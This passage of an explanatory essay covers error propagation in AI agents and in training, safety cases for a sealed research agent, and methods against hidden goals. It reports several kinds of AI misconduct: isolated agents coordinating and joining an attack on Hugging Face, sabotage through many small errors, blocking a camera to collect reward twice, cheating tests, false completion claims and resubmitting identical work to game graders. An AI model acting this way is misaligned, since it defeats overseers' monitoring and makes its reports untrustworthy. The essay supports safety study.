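Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that deleting old mistakes from the agent's context could help. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small language models tend to repeat a failed command when it is still in their context. But deleting the command restores the exact context that led to it, so a model that always responds to the same text in the same way will issue it again.

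The second problem is that the error may have changed something outside the context. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through planning tasks, after the agents had entered a wrong value. They edited the agent's history, left the wrong value in place and let another model continue. They measured how many of the next values (up to three) were correct when that model stopped.

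Adding a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66 percent, compared with 51 percent for an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the history to show that the agent had entered the correct value all along lowered the share from 50 to 44 percent. The correct value was visible in both cases, but the rewritten history suggested that nothing remained to be fixed. (The two edits also differed in other ways, such as who appeared to have written the correct value.)

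Such false records also arise without anyone editing them. The agent declared the task finished in 1,074 of the original runs. In 393 of these, the plan contained a wrong value that the agent's records listed as successfully entered.

Errors can also pass from one session to the next through the work a model produces. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit documents from 52 professional fields and then undo each edit. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merge them again. A perfect model would restore the original each time. Each edit and each reversal took place in a new session, so an error could affect later steps only through the document.

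The table shows how much of the original content each of three leading models from early 2026 preserved. The last column shows how much would remain after 20 edits if every pair of edits did the same proportional damage as the first pair.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 at the initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
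| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |

Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding. The total damage is serious, but it accumulates more slowly over time, whereas one would expect it to speed up if each error made the next more likely. One possible reason is that each workflow repeats a small set of edits, and a repeated edit may damage the same part of the document again. Even so, short tests predict long-run damage poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 preserved almost the same share of the document after two edits, 91.5 and 91.1 percent, but 48.3 and 64.1 percent after 20.

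### Models trained on their own output

Errors can also pass from one generation of models to the next when developers train new models on text or images that older models produced. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem, called "model collapse". According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they showed that training indiscriminately on model output causes "irreversible defects", in which rare events disappear and the model's behavior becomes much narrower.

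When models are trained on other models' output, rare events can disappear by chance alone. Suppose an event occurs in one in a thousand of the current model's outputs, and a developer trains the next model on 1,000 of them. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the event. If the new model learns only the frequencies in its training data, it will never produce the event, and neither will any model trained on its output alone. The loss is then permanent unless the developer goes back to real data.

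Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers do not normally throw away their old data. When the researchers kept the real data and added each generation's output to it, collapse no longer occurred. To see why, suppose each model only estimates the average of a quantity whose spread is known. The first model learns from n real measurements, and each model then generates n new ones. The illustrative table gives each model's expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

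| Training data for each later model | 10th model | 100th model | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| n examples, all from the previous model | 10 | 100 | none |
| n examples, 1% of them new real data | 9.1 | 44 | 50 |
| n examples, 10% of them new real data | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| All earlier data, real and generated | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

In the first row, each model keeps the whole error of the one before and adds its own, so R is effectively 1. New real data pulls every model back toward the truth, which brings R below 1 and limits the total error. In the last row, the new examples are a shrinking share of the total, so the second model's own sampling error is weighted by 1/2, the third's by 1/3, and so on. The squared errors add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to a wider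 range of models and notes that the developer does not need to know which examples are real.

Whether accumulation prevents collapse depends partly on how collapse is defined. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of real data. The last row of the table is a collapse by this standard, because the hundredth model learns from 100n examples and its error would be 0.01 instead of 1.63 if they were all real. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that models can stop improving as their training data grows, even if only 0.1 percent of the data is generated. Both sides can be right, because a model may stop improving without getting steadily worse.

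Researchers have recently focused mostly on the conditions under which collapse occurs. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data that developers retain and how the amount of training data changes over time. It also cites evidence that biased selection of examples can speed up collapse. Developers who filter generated data to remove errors therefore have to check whether they are also removing rare but correct examples.

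## Acceptable errors that serve a single purpose

The errors that language models repeat or pass on spread without any plan. An AI system with a hidden goal could instead choose outputs that together advance that goal. Suppose a coding agent receives 160 tasks, each with 16 equally good solutions, one of which slightly advances a goal that the agent's developer would not want. An agent that picks at random would advance that goal about ten times. An agent that pursues the goal would advance it 160 times, and a reviewer who scores one solution at a time would still give it full marks.

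If the reviewer knew which goal to look for, she would find the pattern at once, because she would expect ten such choices and see 160. But she doesn't know the goal, and she may never see the solutions side by side.

### The research agent and the count Z

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues rests on four key claims. The fourth, which addresses part of this problem, is that the research agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome if its error rate is at most ε.

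Developers send the agent, in its sealed data center, research questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days, and let it run for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. During that time it can use the data center's computers however it likes. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data center. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. (A second copy of the model advises the developers but cannot run code. It needs its own safety argument, and the developers also have to show that the two copies cannot secretly work together.)

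The agent can affect the outside world only through its output or by escaping. Buhl and colleagues therefore consider three dangers: false research, malicious code in the output, and escape. They work out the argument only for false research.

They have no good way to tell which errors the judges will miss, or how harmful those errors would be, so they treat the agent as a highly competent adversary that uses every missed error to do as much damage as possible. They mention that one could instead argue that judges catch the most severe errors and miss only mild ones. That would make the claim easier to defend, but it requires evidence about errors that nobody has noticed.

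Z is the smallest number of individually bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. A bad action might be faking data, running a misleading experiment or leaving a bug in the code. The developers use threat modeling to argue that sabotage would take at least Z such actions, then calculate that the agent is very unlikely to take that many in one run. This is the threshold case from earlier, except that the reset returns the count to zero after every run.

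### How likely a run is to reach Z

In an illustrative run, the agent takes 1,000 actions, ε is 0.01 and Z is 20. The agent makes ten errors on average and, if errors are independent, has about a 0.3 percent chance of making 20 or more. If errors carry over from one run to the next, the expected total after two runs is 20, and the chance of reaching Z rises to about 53 percent. After three runs it is 98 percent. The table also shows results for slightly lower and higher values of Z.

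| Bad actions needed (Z) | One isolated run | At least one of 100 isolated runs | Two runs, errors carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8% | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 28% | 53% |
| 25 | 0.004% | 0.4% | 16% |

The result depends heavily on Z, which experts must estimate by imagining how sabotage might work. If the true value is 15 instead of 20, an isolated run is about 25 times as dangerous. The error rate matters just as much. At ε = 0.02, a single isolated run has a 53 percent chance of reaching 20 errors, the same chance as two connected runs at the lower rate. Even with perfect resets, the risk grows with the number of runs, and an agent that does two a day completes 100 in 50 days.

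Assuming that errors are independent can understate the risk, because an agent that coordinates its errors has no reason to spread them at random, and ε limits only their average frequency. Over 100 runs of 1,000 actions each, an error rate of one percent allows 1,000 errors. The agent could make 20 errors in each of 50 runs and none in the others, so that half of all runs would reach Z.

Unless errors are independent, an average of ten per run guarantees only that at most 10/Z of runs reach Z errors. To lower this limit to one percent, either Z would have to be 1,000, so that sabotage required every action in a run to be bad, or ε would have to be 0.0002. Retraining does not help, because these are the errors the training signal misses. Buhl and colleagues propose using a probability distribution over ε in the calculation. Such a distribution could allow for occasional runs with many errors,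 but the developers would need some evidence for its shape. They should probably assume the worst about the timing of errors, as they already do about the harm of each one.

### Resets and isolation

Buhl and colleagues list several "defeaters", conditions that would undermine the argument. Continued training may make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions and Z falls. The developers may not follow their own protocol, so the paper suggests committing to regular outside checks. The agent might also tamper with the protocol, for example by disabling its own retraining.

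An agent could also carry out sabotage slowly, through statements that mislead without being false. Resets make this harder by giving the agent fewer opportunities to coordinate. Buhl and colleagues suggest adding measures against suspicious correlations between outputs over long periods.

The calculation for a single run also fails if runs can coordinate. The agent might interfere with the reset, or the runs might coordinate without exchanging anything because they all use the same underlying model. No reset can prevent the second kind of coordination. In the coding example, 160 separate copies with the same hidden goal would each pick the solution that advances it, without needing to know what the others had done.

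After a reset, the developers still have the papers they accepted, and later research may build on them. They also still have the model, whose parameters have changed through training on its actions in earlier runs.

When UK AISI (the AI Security Institute) posted the safety case on a forum, one commenter doubted that the setup would hold because he expected the debaters, the simulated judge or all of them together to talk a human into letting them out. Marie Buhl (commenting as Marie_DB) agreed that key claim 4 "is the weakest part" of the sketch. She said the paper should have put more emphasis on the risk that people would not maintain the deployment setup, because the agent might persuade them or interfere with the training process inside the data center. The team had spent less time on this claim because it ultimately wants to address high-stakes settings, where the argument will look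 quite different. But she was more optimistic than the commenter that, for a period, other controls could handle these problems and debate could help catch subtler sabotage.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows that isolation can fail in practice. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within about five days, and that about 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

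Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. One reason was that some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the rest. A developer who scored each of those runs separately might have seen only an ordinary failure, although the runs mainly affected what other agents could do.

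The comparison with the sealed data center is imperfect. OpenAI's agents ran at the same time, whereas Buhl and colleagues' runs happen one after another, with a reset in between. The agents also communicated openly enough to leave a long record, so the incident provides little evidence about coordination through subtle choices. It still shows that developers should test isolation before they use 0.3 percent instead of 53 percent in a safety case.

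### Correct answers that serve a hidden goal

Z counts errors, and the coding agent with 16 good solutions per task makes none, no matter how often it advances its goal. In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful errors" may call for other methods, one of which they were developing at the time.

*Unexploitable search*, a post from the same institute, describes the method and calls the underlying difficulty the exploitable search problem. This problem arises when a task has many acceptable answers and a misaligned system chooses among them to serve a goal that spans many tasks. In the post's example, an AI system advises researchers on which experiments to run first. Its advice is sound, but it systematically leaves out things the researchers have overlooked.

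One commenter objected that this example is sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance. If the judges could recognize the omission, they would prefer an answer without it, so the training signal could penalize it. He considers the central case to be an answer that does well on everything people can check while very subtly pursuing something else.

In reply, the post's author described two situations in which such comparisons may not be enough. In the first, the system easily finds a harmful answer, but nobody can easily explain what is wrong with it. In the second, people can recognize any single catastrophic step but not preparations spread over many steps, perhaps because whoever reviews one step cannot see the earlier ones.

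*Unexploitable search* considers an agent whose answers are scored by a visible reward and whose average score is close to the best achievable. Such an agent might use its remaining freedom in choosing answers to increase a second, secret reward or to send hidden information. If a task has 1,024 equally good answers, the choice among them can carry ten bits, so 100 such tasks can carry 1,000. Random choices carry no information. Roughly, an agent that cannot use its choices to send information will also find it hard to use them for a secret goal.

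The natural remedy is therefore to make the agent choose at random among good answers. Some training methods already reward randomness, and in theory their optimum is an agent that gives each answer with probability proportional to its reward. But this optimum is usually too hard to reach, and an agent that falls short of it can add randomness where it makes no difference, for example by varying the names of variables in a program.

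Cryptographic hashing offers another way to force random choices. A hash function turns any answer into a string of bits that looks random, and the developer could accept only answers whose first m bits are all zero. With m = 10, about one answer in 1,024 qualifies, so the agent can keep trying until it finds one. But a long program might leave the agent thousands of bits of freedom, and removing even 1,000 of them would require m = 1,000. Only about one answer in 10³⁰¹ would then qualify, and no agent could find one.

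### A game that rewards unpredictability

*Unexploitable search* instead proposes a zero-sum game, in which one player wins whatever the other loses. Alice is the system that answers questions, and Bob is a second AI system that tries to catch her being predictable. Each round goes as follows:

1. Bob sees the question and picks a classifier, a rule that labels every possible answer "evil" or "not evil". He does not show it to Alice.
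2. Alice gives an answer.
3. If Bob's classifier labels the answer "not evil", Alice wins.
4. If it labels the answer "evil", Bob tries to produce an answer that scores about as well and is not evil by the same rule. He wins if he succeeds and loses if he fails.

Bob's labels need not reflect real harm. He wins when Alice gives one kind of answer although another would have scored just as well. Suppose a question has ten equally good answers and Alice always gives the first. Bob can pick a classifier that accepts only the second and win every time. If Alice gives the first answer half the time and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, Bob can accept only one of those nine, and Alice will win one round in 18. Her best strategy is to give all ten equally often, which lets her win one round in ten.

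Bob picks at random among classifiers that each accept a single good-enough answer, and Alice picks at random among all good-enough answers. These strategies are the game's equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The post proves this for players with unlimited computing power and answers that are either good enough or not.

Some answers that score well may still be harmful, so the post adds the symmetric solutions assumption, which says that every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar visible reward. For example, a program with a hidden flaw might have a similar program without it. If Alice picks at random, at least half of her answers should be good.

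The assumption as stated does not quite guarantee that conclusion, because several bad answers may share the same good neighbor. If a sound program has nine variants, each with a different hidden flaw, every bad answer is close to a good one, but a random choice among the ten is sound only one time in ten. For a random choice to be sound at least half the time, each bad answer needs its own good partner.

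With unlimited computing power, the game leads to the same result as rewarding randomness directly. It may have an advantage if Bob's classifiers are restricted. For example, each classifier could use a short written prompt and label an answer "evil" if the prompt makes a language model less likely to produce it. Few short prompts describe an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would gain little by randomizing names. If short prompts can describe every property that matters for safety, training might converge much faster. But Bob is an AI system too, and if he shares Alice's hidden goal, he may deliberately avoid the classifiers that would expose it.

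### The objection that half the answers would be bad

A commenter argued that the game could make a good system worse. Suppose the developers restrict Bob to classifiers that detect real harm. If Alice always gives harmless answers, she always wins, so Bob has a reason to reverse the labels and call harmless answers evil. Alice then does best by giving harmful answers about half the time, even if she would otherwise never give them. The commenter did not see how the developers could admit classifiers for harm without also admitting their opposites, or how they could reduce the rate of harmful answers from one half to nearly zero.

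The author first replied that the ideal random strategy would be almost entirely good, because most high-scoring answers are harmless. The commenter answered that this argument relied on the theoretical optimum that restricted classifiers were meant to avoid.

The author replied more fully that only a tiny share of possible classifiers concern safety. Against a harmless Alice, Bob would mostly use classifiers unrelated to safety, such as one that checks whether an answer draws on a particular paper, and these would only make her answers more varied. Against an Alice with a hidden goal, he would look for classifiers whose accepted answers rarely serve that goal, which would make it hard for her to serve it on every task. The author also argued that labels for harm and their opposites are not symmetric, because an answer that is harmful in many ways would probably look bad and lose visible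 reward.

The author then distinguished three things the game might achieve, in increasing order of ambition: keeping Alice's answers varied, keeping her from consistently serving any one side goal, or making every kind of harmful answer rare. Only the last would be enough in a high-stakes setting, and the author doubted that the assumption it requires would hold if, for example, the harm were a backdoor in code and Bob's classifiers came from prompts. He largely accepted the objection on that point.

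Whether half is good enough depends on what the hidden goal requires. Suppose each answer is bad with probability one half, independently of the others. A plan that needs 20 particular answers to be bad succeeds about once in a million attempts. But if any 20 bad answers are enough, an agent that gives 1,000 answers will produce about 500 and is practically certain to succeed. Random choice therefore protects against plans whose parts have to fit together, but it does not help when only the number of bad answers matters, as in key claim 4.

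The proposal also needs experiments. The author described one in which researchers would train a model to imitate code with security flaws and then train it in the game. If the rate of flaws returned to normal within a reasonable number of training steps, he would be fairly confident that the method was useful.

### Staying close to what people would do

The commenter preferred to penalize an AI system for departing from human behavior. In this proposal, a person takes over partway through a task and continues as effectively and safely as she can. Developers train a model to imitate such continuations, then train the AI system with a penalty on its KL divergence from the imitator, which measures how far the system's probabilities depart from the imitator's.

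In the coding example, suppose people would choose each of the 16 solutions equally often. An agent that always picks the one that serves its goal has a KL divergence of 4 bits per task, or 640 bits over 160 tasks. The developers do not need to know the goal, because a fixed preference for any other solution would produce the same divergence. A mild preference produces much less. An agent that picks the useful solution one time in eight, instead of one in 16, advances its goal about 20 times instead of ten, with a total divergence of only about 6 bits.

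The penalty also discourages unusually good work. If an agent finds an excellent solution that people would choose only once in a thousand times, using it consistently adds about ten bits to the penalty per task. One participant in the discussion, who wrote *Unexploitable search*, similarly worried that the method would hold a system back once it surpassed human ability. The method also needs people to keep supplying new demonstrations, as DAgger does. He did not want to depend on these for AI research by highly capable systems, but said he might come to prefer this method if he had cheap access to sufficiently capable people. Both sides agreed that the penalty could be useful, but nobody had compared the two methods directly.

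### Training without rewards for later steps

A system can also learn a multi-step plan because training rewards it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and includes at least two steps that are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that reward. The gain from these steps is superadditive, like the harm from an agent deleting both copies of the customer records.

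Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval trains each action only on its immediate reward and on an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later. This judgment resembles an estimate of one-step loss with the sign reversed. The overseer must not base it on what happens afterwards, so an action gets no credit for setting up a trick that succeeds at a later step.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which also credits the first step with rewards from the second, taught the model to write correct but trivial tests. A model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld.

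In another experiment, an agent in a simple grid world could block a camera and collect a reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that agents used this trick in 91.5 percent of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA. Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with one learned from examples. The best agent trained this way still never used the trick, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent with the ideal overseer. Heath's training runs had at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original, so the agent may not have had time to learn.

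MONA does not prevent tricks that need only one step, so Farquhar and colleagues advise choosing steps small enough that no single one can have an unacceptably dangerous effect. They also found that multi-step hacking returned when approval depended on simulated outcomes. Agents learn only strategies that an overseer can appreciate beforehand, so they miss good ones that people do not understand. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, whose risks they considered limited in early 2025.

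*Unexploitable search* acknowledges that its problem overlaps with the one MONA addresses. But MONA removes an incentive that training would otherwise create, whereas the game is meant to constrain a system that may already have a hidden goal. In the coding example, all 16 solutions earn the same reward and the same approval. MONA would not lead the agent to prefer the solution that serves its goal, but an agent that already preferred that solution would have no reason to stop choosing it.

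## Research led astray by shared errors

Research can reach a badly wrong conclusion even if nobody sabotages it and nearly every paper is correct. Developers already use AI agents for some alignment research, and some hope to rely on that research when deciding whether the next system is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that such a research program could convince its own researchers that a dangerous system is safe.

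Counting errors paper by paper might give no warning. Suppose ten papers are all correct, including their stated uncertainty, but a developer draws too strong a conclusion from them and deploys a dangerous system. The error rate across the papers is zero, and the decision to deploy accounts for the whole one-step loss.

### Agents that assess their successors

Bowkis and colleagues picture AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the one before. Human researchers and many copies of Agent N study how to align Agent N+1. They combine their results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If this probability is high enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, and it joins the research on Agent N+2. The plan requires an Agent 0 that is not scheming. The hope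 is that if each step in capability is small, every agent can do the research needed to align its successor.

Suppose that Agent N+1 would scheme unless the research succeeds, and that each assessment has a two percent chance of wrongly approving it. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one wrong approval is about 18 percent if the mistakes are independent. It is lower if the same blind spot affects every generation, because one failure is enough to break the chain and further failures add little. Within a generation, however, shared errors raise the chance of a wrong approval, because researchers count on one study to catch what another missed.

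Bowkis and colleagues focus on errors that nobody notices. They set aside sabotage by a scheming agent, which would also break the chain, and cases where researchers know they have failed to find a solution. They trace the unnoticed errors to "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgment about them is systematically flawed.

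Alignment research contains many tasks of the hard kind because researchers cannot measure what they care about. They can't safely put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. They use proxies instead, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge how much a proxy result reveals about the system's behavior when the stakes are real. At first people would make most of these judgments. Later, agents would invent the metrics and write the assessments, and human researchers would be more like a funding body that reads reports from its projects.

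### Errors that reviewers miss

Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find. One reason is that developers train agents on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the rest.

This is hard to see from the outside. Suppose that in every thousand results, an untrained agent makes 90 errors that reviewers would catch and 10 that they would miss. Training removes 90 percent of the first kind and none of the second. The agent now makes 19 errors instead of 100, and reviewers find 9 instead of 90, so by either count it has improved greatly. But 10 errors per thousand still get past review, as before, and reviewers now catch less than half of all errors. If training also rewards results that merely look right, the number that get past review will rise.

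Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the file name. Models can also recognize who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they may recognize a test from signs that a human reviewer would never check. Agents also produce so much work that people feel pressure to review it quickly, and some solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

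Current errors are often cruder than this. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own 2026 reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29 percent of samples. Reviewers can catch many such errors fairly easily. The figures show that the tendency exists, but they come from tasks chosen to provoke it.

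### How a flawed metric spreads

An error in a metric affects every project that uses it. At present, people usually define the metrics that agents optimize, such as "performance gap recovered", which measures how much of a strong model's ability survives when a weaker one supervises its training. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually design their own metrics, with flaws that are harder to spot, and all later work that optimizes such a metric will inherit its flaws. In the branching model, a flawed metric would be an error with a very large R.

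Optimization also makes the flaw matter more. Suppose a metric of honesty also gives credit for a cautious tone, and that across a few hundred training methods, real honesty and tone vary independently and contribute equally to the differences in score. If researchers pick the method with the highest score, on average half of its lead over a typical method will come from tone. If that half had come from random noise, running the method again would have exposed it. But the metric gives credit for tone on every run, so any number of replications with the same metric will confirm the full gain.

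### Ten studies that agree

Even a set of papers without errors can mislead whoever combines them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that a study comes out positive with probability 0.9 if the system is safe and 0.3 if it isn't. One positive result then favors "safe" by 3 to 1. Ten independent positive results favor it by 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

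Now suppose that all ten studies share an assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, and that if it is false, every study comes out positive whether or not the system is safe. The probability of ten positive results is then

- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.414 if the system is safe, and
- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.100 if it is not.

The ratio is about 4 to 1, so a developer who began with even odds should now put the chance that the system is unsafe at about one in five. If she treated the studies as independent, she would put it at one in 59,000. The ten studies together provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones.

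The table shows how strongly different numbers of studies favor "safe" when all of them are positive.

| Positive studies | Independent | Shared assumption, 10% chance of being false | Shared assumption, 1% chance of being false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 6.4 to 1 | 37 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,000 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 | 35 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 2.1 to 1 | 13 to 1 |

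If the studies share an assumption that may be false, the evidence for safety weakens again after the first few positive results. Ten sound studies of a safe system would all come out positive only 35 percent of the time, but they would always do so if the assumption were false. Unanimous results are therefore partly evidence that the studies are flawed. For the developer who began with even odds, ten positive results raise the chance that the assumption is false from 10 to 39 percent.

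On the extreme premise that a false assumption makes every study positive, a single negative result would strengthen the case for "safe" because it would show that the assumption is true. Nine positive results and one negative would then favor "safe" by about 2,800 to 1. If a false assumption only makes unsafe systems look exactly like safe ones, ten positive results favor "safe" by about 10 to 1, and a negative result no longer shows that the assumption is true.

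In both versions, as long as every result is positive, the combined strength of the evidence cannot exceed 1 divided by the chance that the assumption is false. If that chance is 10 percent, more positive results, even from better studies, cannot strengthen the developer's evidence beyond 10 to 1. She would learn more by testing the assumption itself.

Studies may rest on the same mistaken assumption without the reader knowing what it is. Bowkis and colleagues list three places where studies can acquire a common flaw. The agents share weights, training data and reward models, the human reviewers share biases, and the research process has its own standard methods and concepts. Some of the resulting dependencies are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique. Others can't be found by comparing papers two at a time. For example, if two people each toss a coin and a third records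 whether the coins match, any two of the three results are independent, but any two together determine the third.

Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that treated this as out of scope fails at once. The models that banks used to price mortgage securities before 2008 failed in a similar way. Analysts had used data from years when house prices only rose to estimate how closely defaults were linked. When prices fell, loans that had looked nearly independent defaulted together.

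Bowkis and colleagues consider having an agent pick out a few key papers, which would leave fewer dependencies to work out, but developers would then have to trust the agent's judgment about which papers matter. They also mention Bayesian belief networks, which engineers use in safety cases to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These networks can represent only the dependencies that somebody has thought of.

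### What automated researchers have done so far

The most encouraging evidence so far concerns problems that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce misbehavior in small open-weight models. They studied ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. The agents optimized for performance on three to five public benchmarks per problem, and the researchers threw out methods that significantly reduced a model's general abilities.

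The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate audit using simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehavior, the treated models did better than the untreated ones in almost every case. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

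Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, noise would typically put the highest score more than 2.5 standard deviations above the true value.

In the same study, agents' gains carried over to new tests when they optimized several benchmarks from different sources, but not when they optimized only one. The scoring rule helped because it was a geometric mean of the improvements. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 60 percent but a geometric mean of zero. Several imperfect metrics can therefore protect against each other's flaws, as long as they don't all share the same flaw.

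The agents proposed 1,601 methods across all runs, but many were similar. Ninety-eight percent of the methods against flattery trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and 95 percent of those against power seeking used a single family of techniques. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. The agents did switch approaches on two problems when another worked better. Still, if a popular technique has a weakness that the benchmarks miss, most of the proposals will share it.

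Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of those 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which also approved their code before each run and confirmed suspected cheating afterwards. The 2.4 percent may therefore leave out cheating that the model does not recognize.

In an early test on a more capable system, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version reached 65 percent on the audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But this time the agent was optimizing the audit score, so the audit was no longer an independent check. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of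 automating work that is harder to supervise. They did not test whether their gains last through extensive further training.

Agents have done worse on less tightly defined tasks. In another series of experiments in 2026, groups of four to six Claude agents worked on alignment tasks, and a leaderboard ranked their submissions. One task was to gather evidence for a blog post, which other language models graded. The agents soon worked out that the grading was noisy and began resubmitting identical text, hoping for a high score. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers told the agents to try something new, changed the scoring and supplied a better draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting.

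The researchers then repeated the task with a different Claude model, more time and no interventions. The new agents settled on the same trick. Both groups also chose the same unusual main evidence, Claude's share of the changes to a piece of testing software, although nobody had suggested it.

Good outcomes repeated themselves as well. In a task about planting hidden behaviors that survive further training, the agents found that the official metric was too easy, built harder ones for themselves and produced a useful result. A second group did much the same. With only one rerun of each task, these experiments do not show how often agents converge. They do suggest that a rerun by similar agents is a poor substitute for independent replication, because the agents may repeat a mistake as readily as a discovery. (The blog post task also told the agents which conclusion to argue for, which may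 have encouraged them to game it.)

### How citations can turn a hypothesis into a fact

People can produce the same pattern without any AI. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces the belief that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibers produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages them. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped how they cited one another.

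Four papers with supporting data had become authorities in the field. All came from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibers in 28 and five or fewer in each of the rest, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibers. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each.

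The laboratory's reputation does not explain the difference, because two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory. Other researchers left out the critical data, which nobody had refuted.

Review articles then amplified the claim. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to another through the papers they cite. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold and supportive paths 777-fold, to about 220,000. A single review, which contained no original data on the question, lay on 63 percent of all paths. Some statements also became more certain as they were cited. One paper suggested that the protein deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come first.

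Greenberg tested whether selective citation was responsible by simulating a network in which every supportive statement also cited the critical data available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers also became authorities. This is good evidence about how the belief gained its standing, but it concerns one belief in one specialty and does not measure how common such cases are.

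Researchers can make these errors in good faith. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists* (2019), a researcher who studies children's language problems recalls giving talks that cited three twin studies pointing to strong genetic effects. For a year or two she left out a fourth study with very different findings, although she knew the results well and had worked with its authors. She noticed the omission only when she wrote a review of the subject.

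### Does iteration correct the errors?

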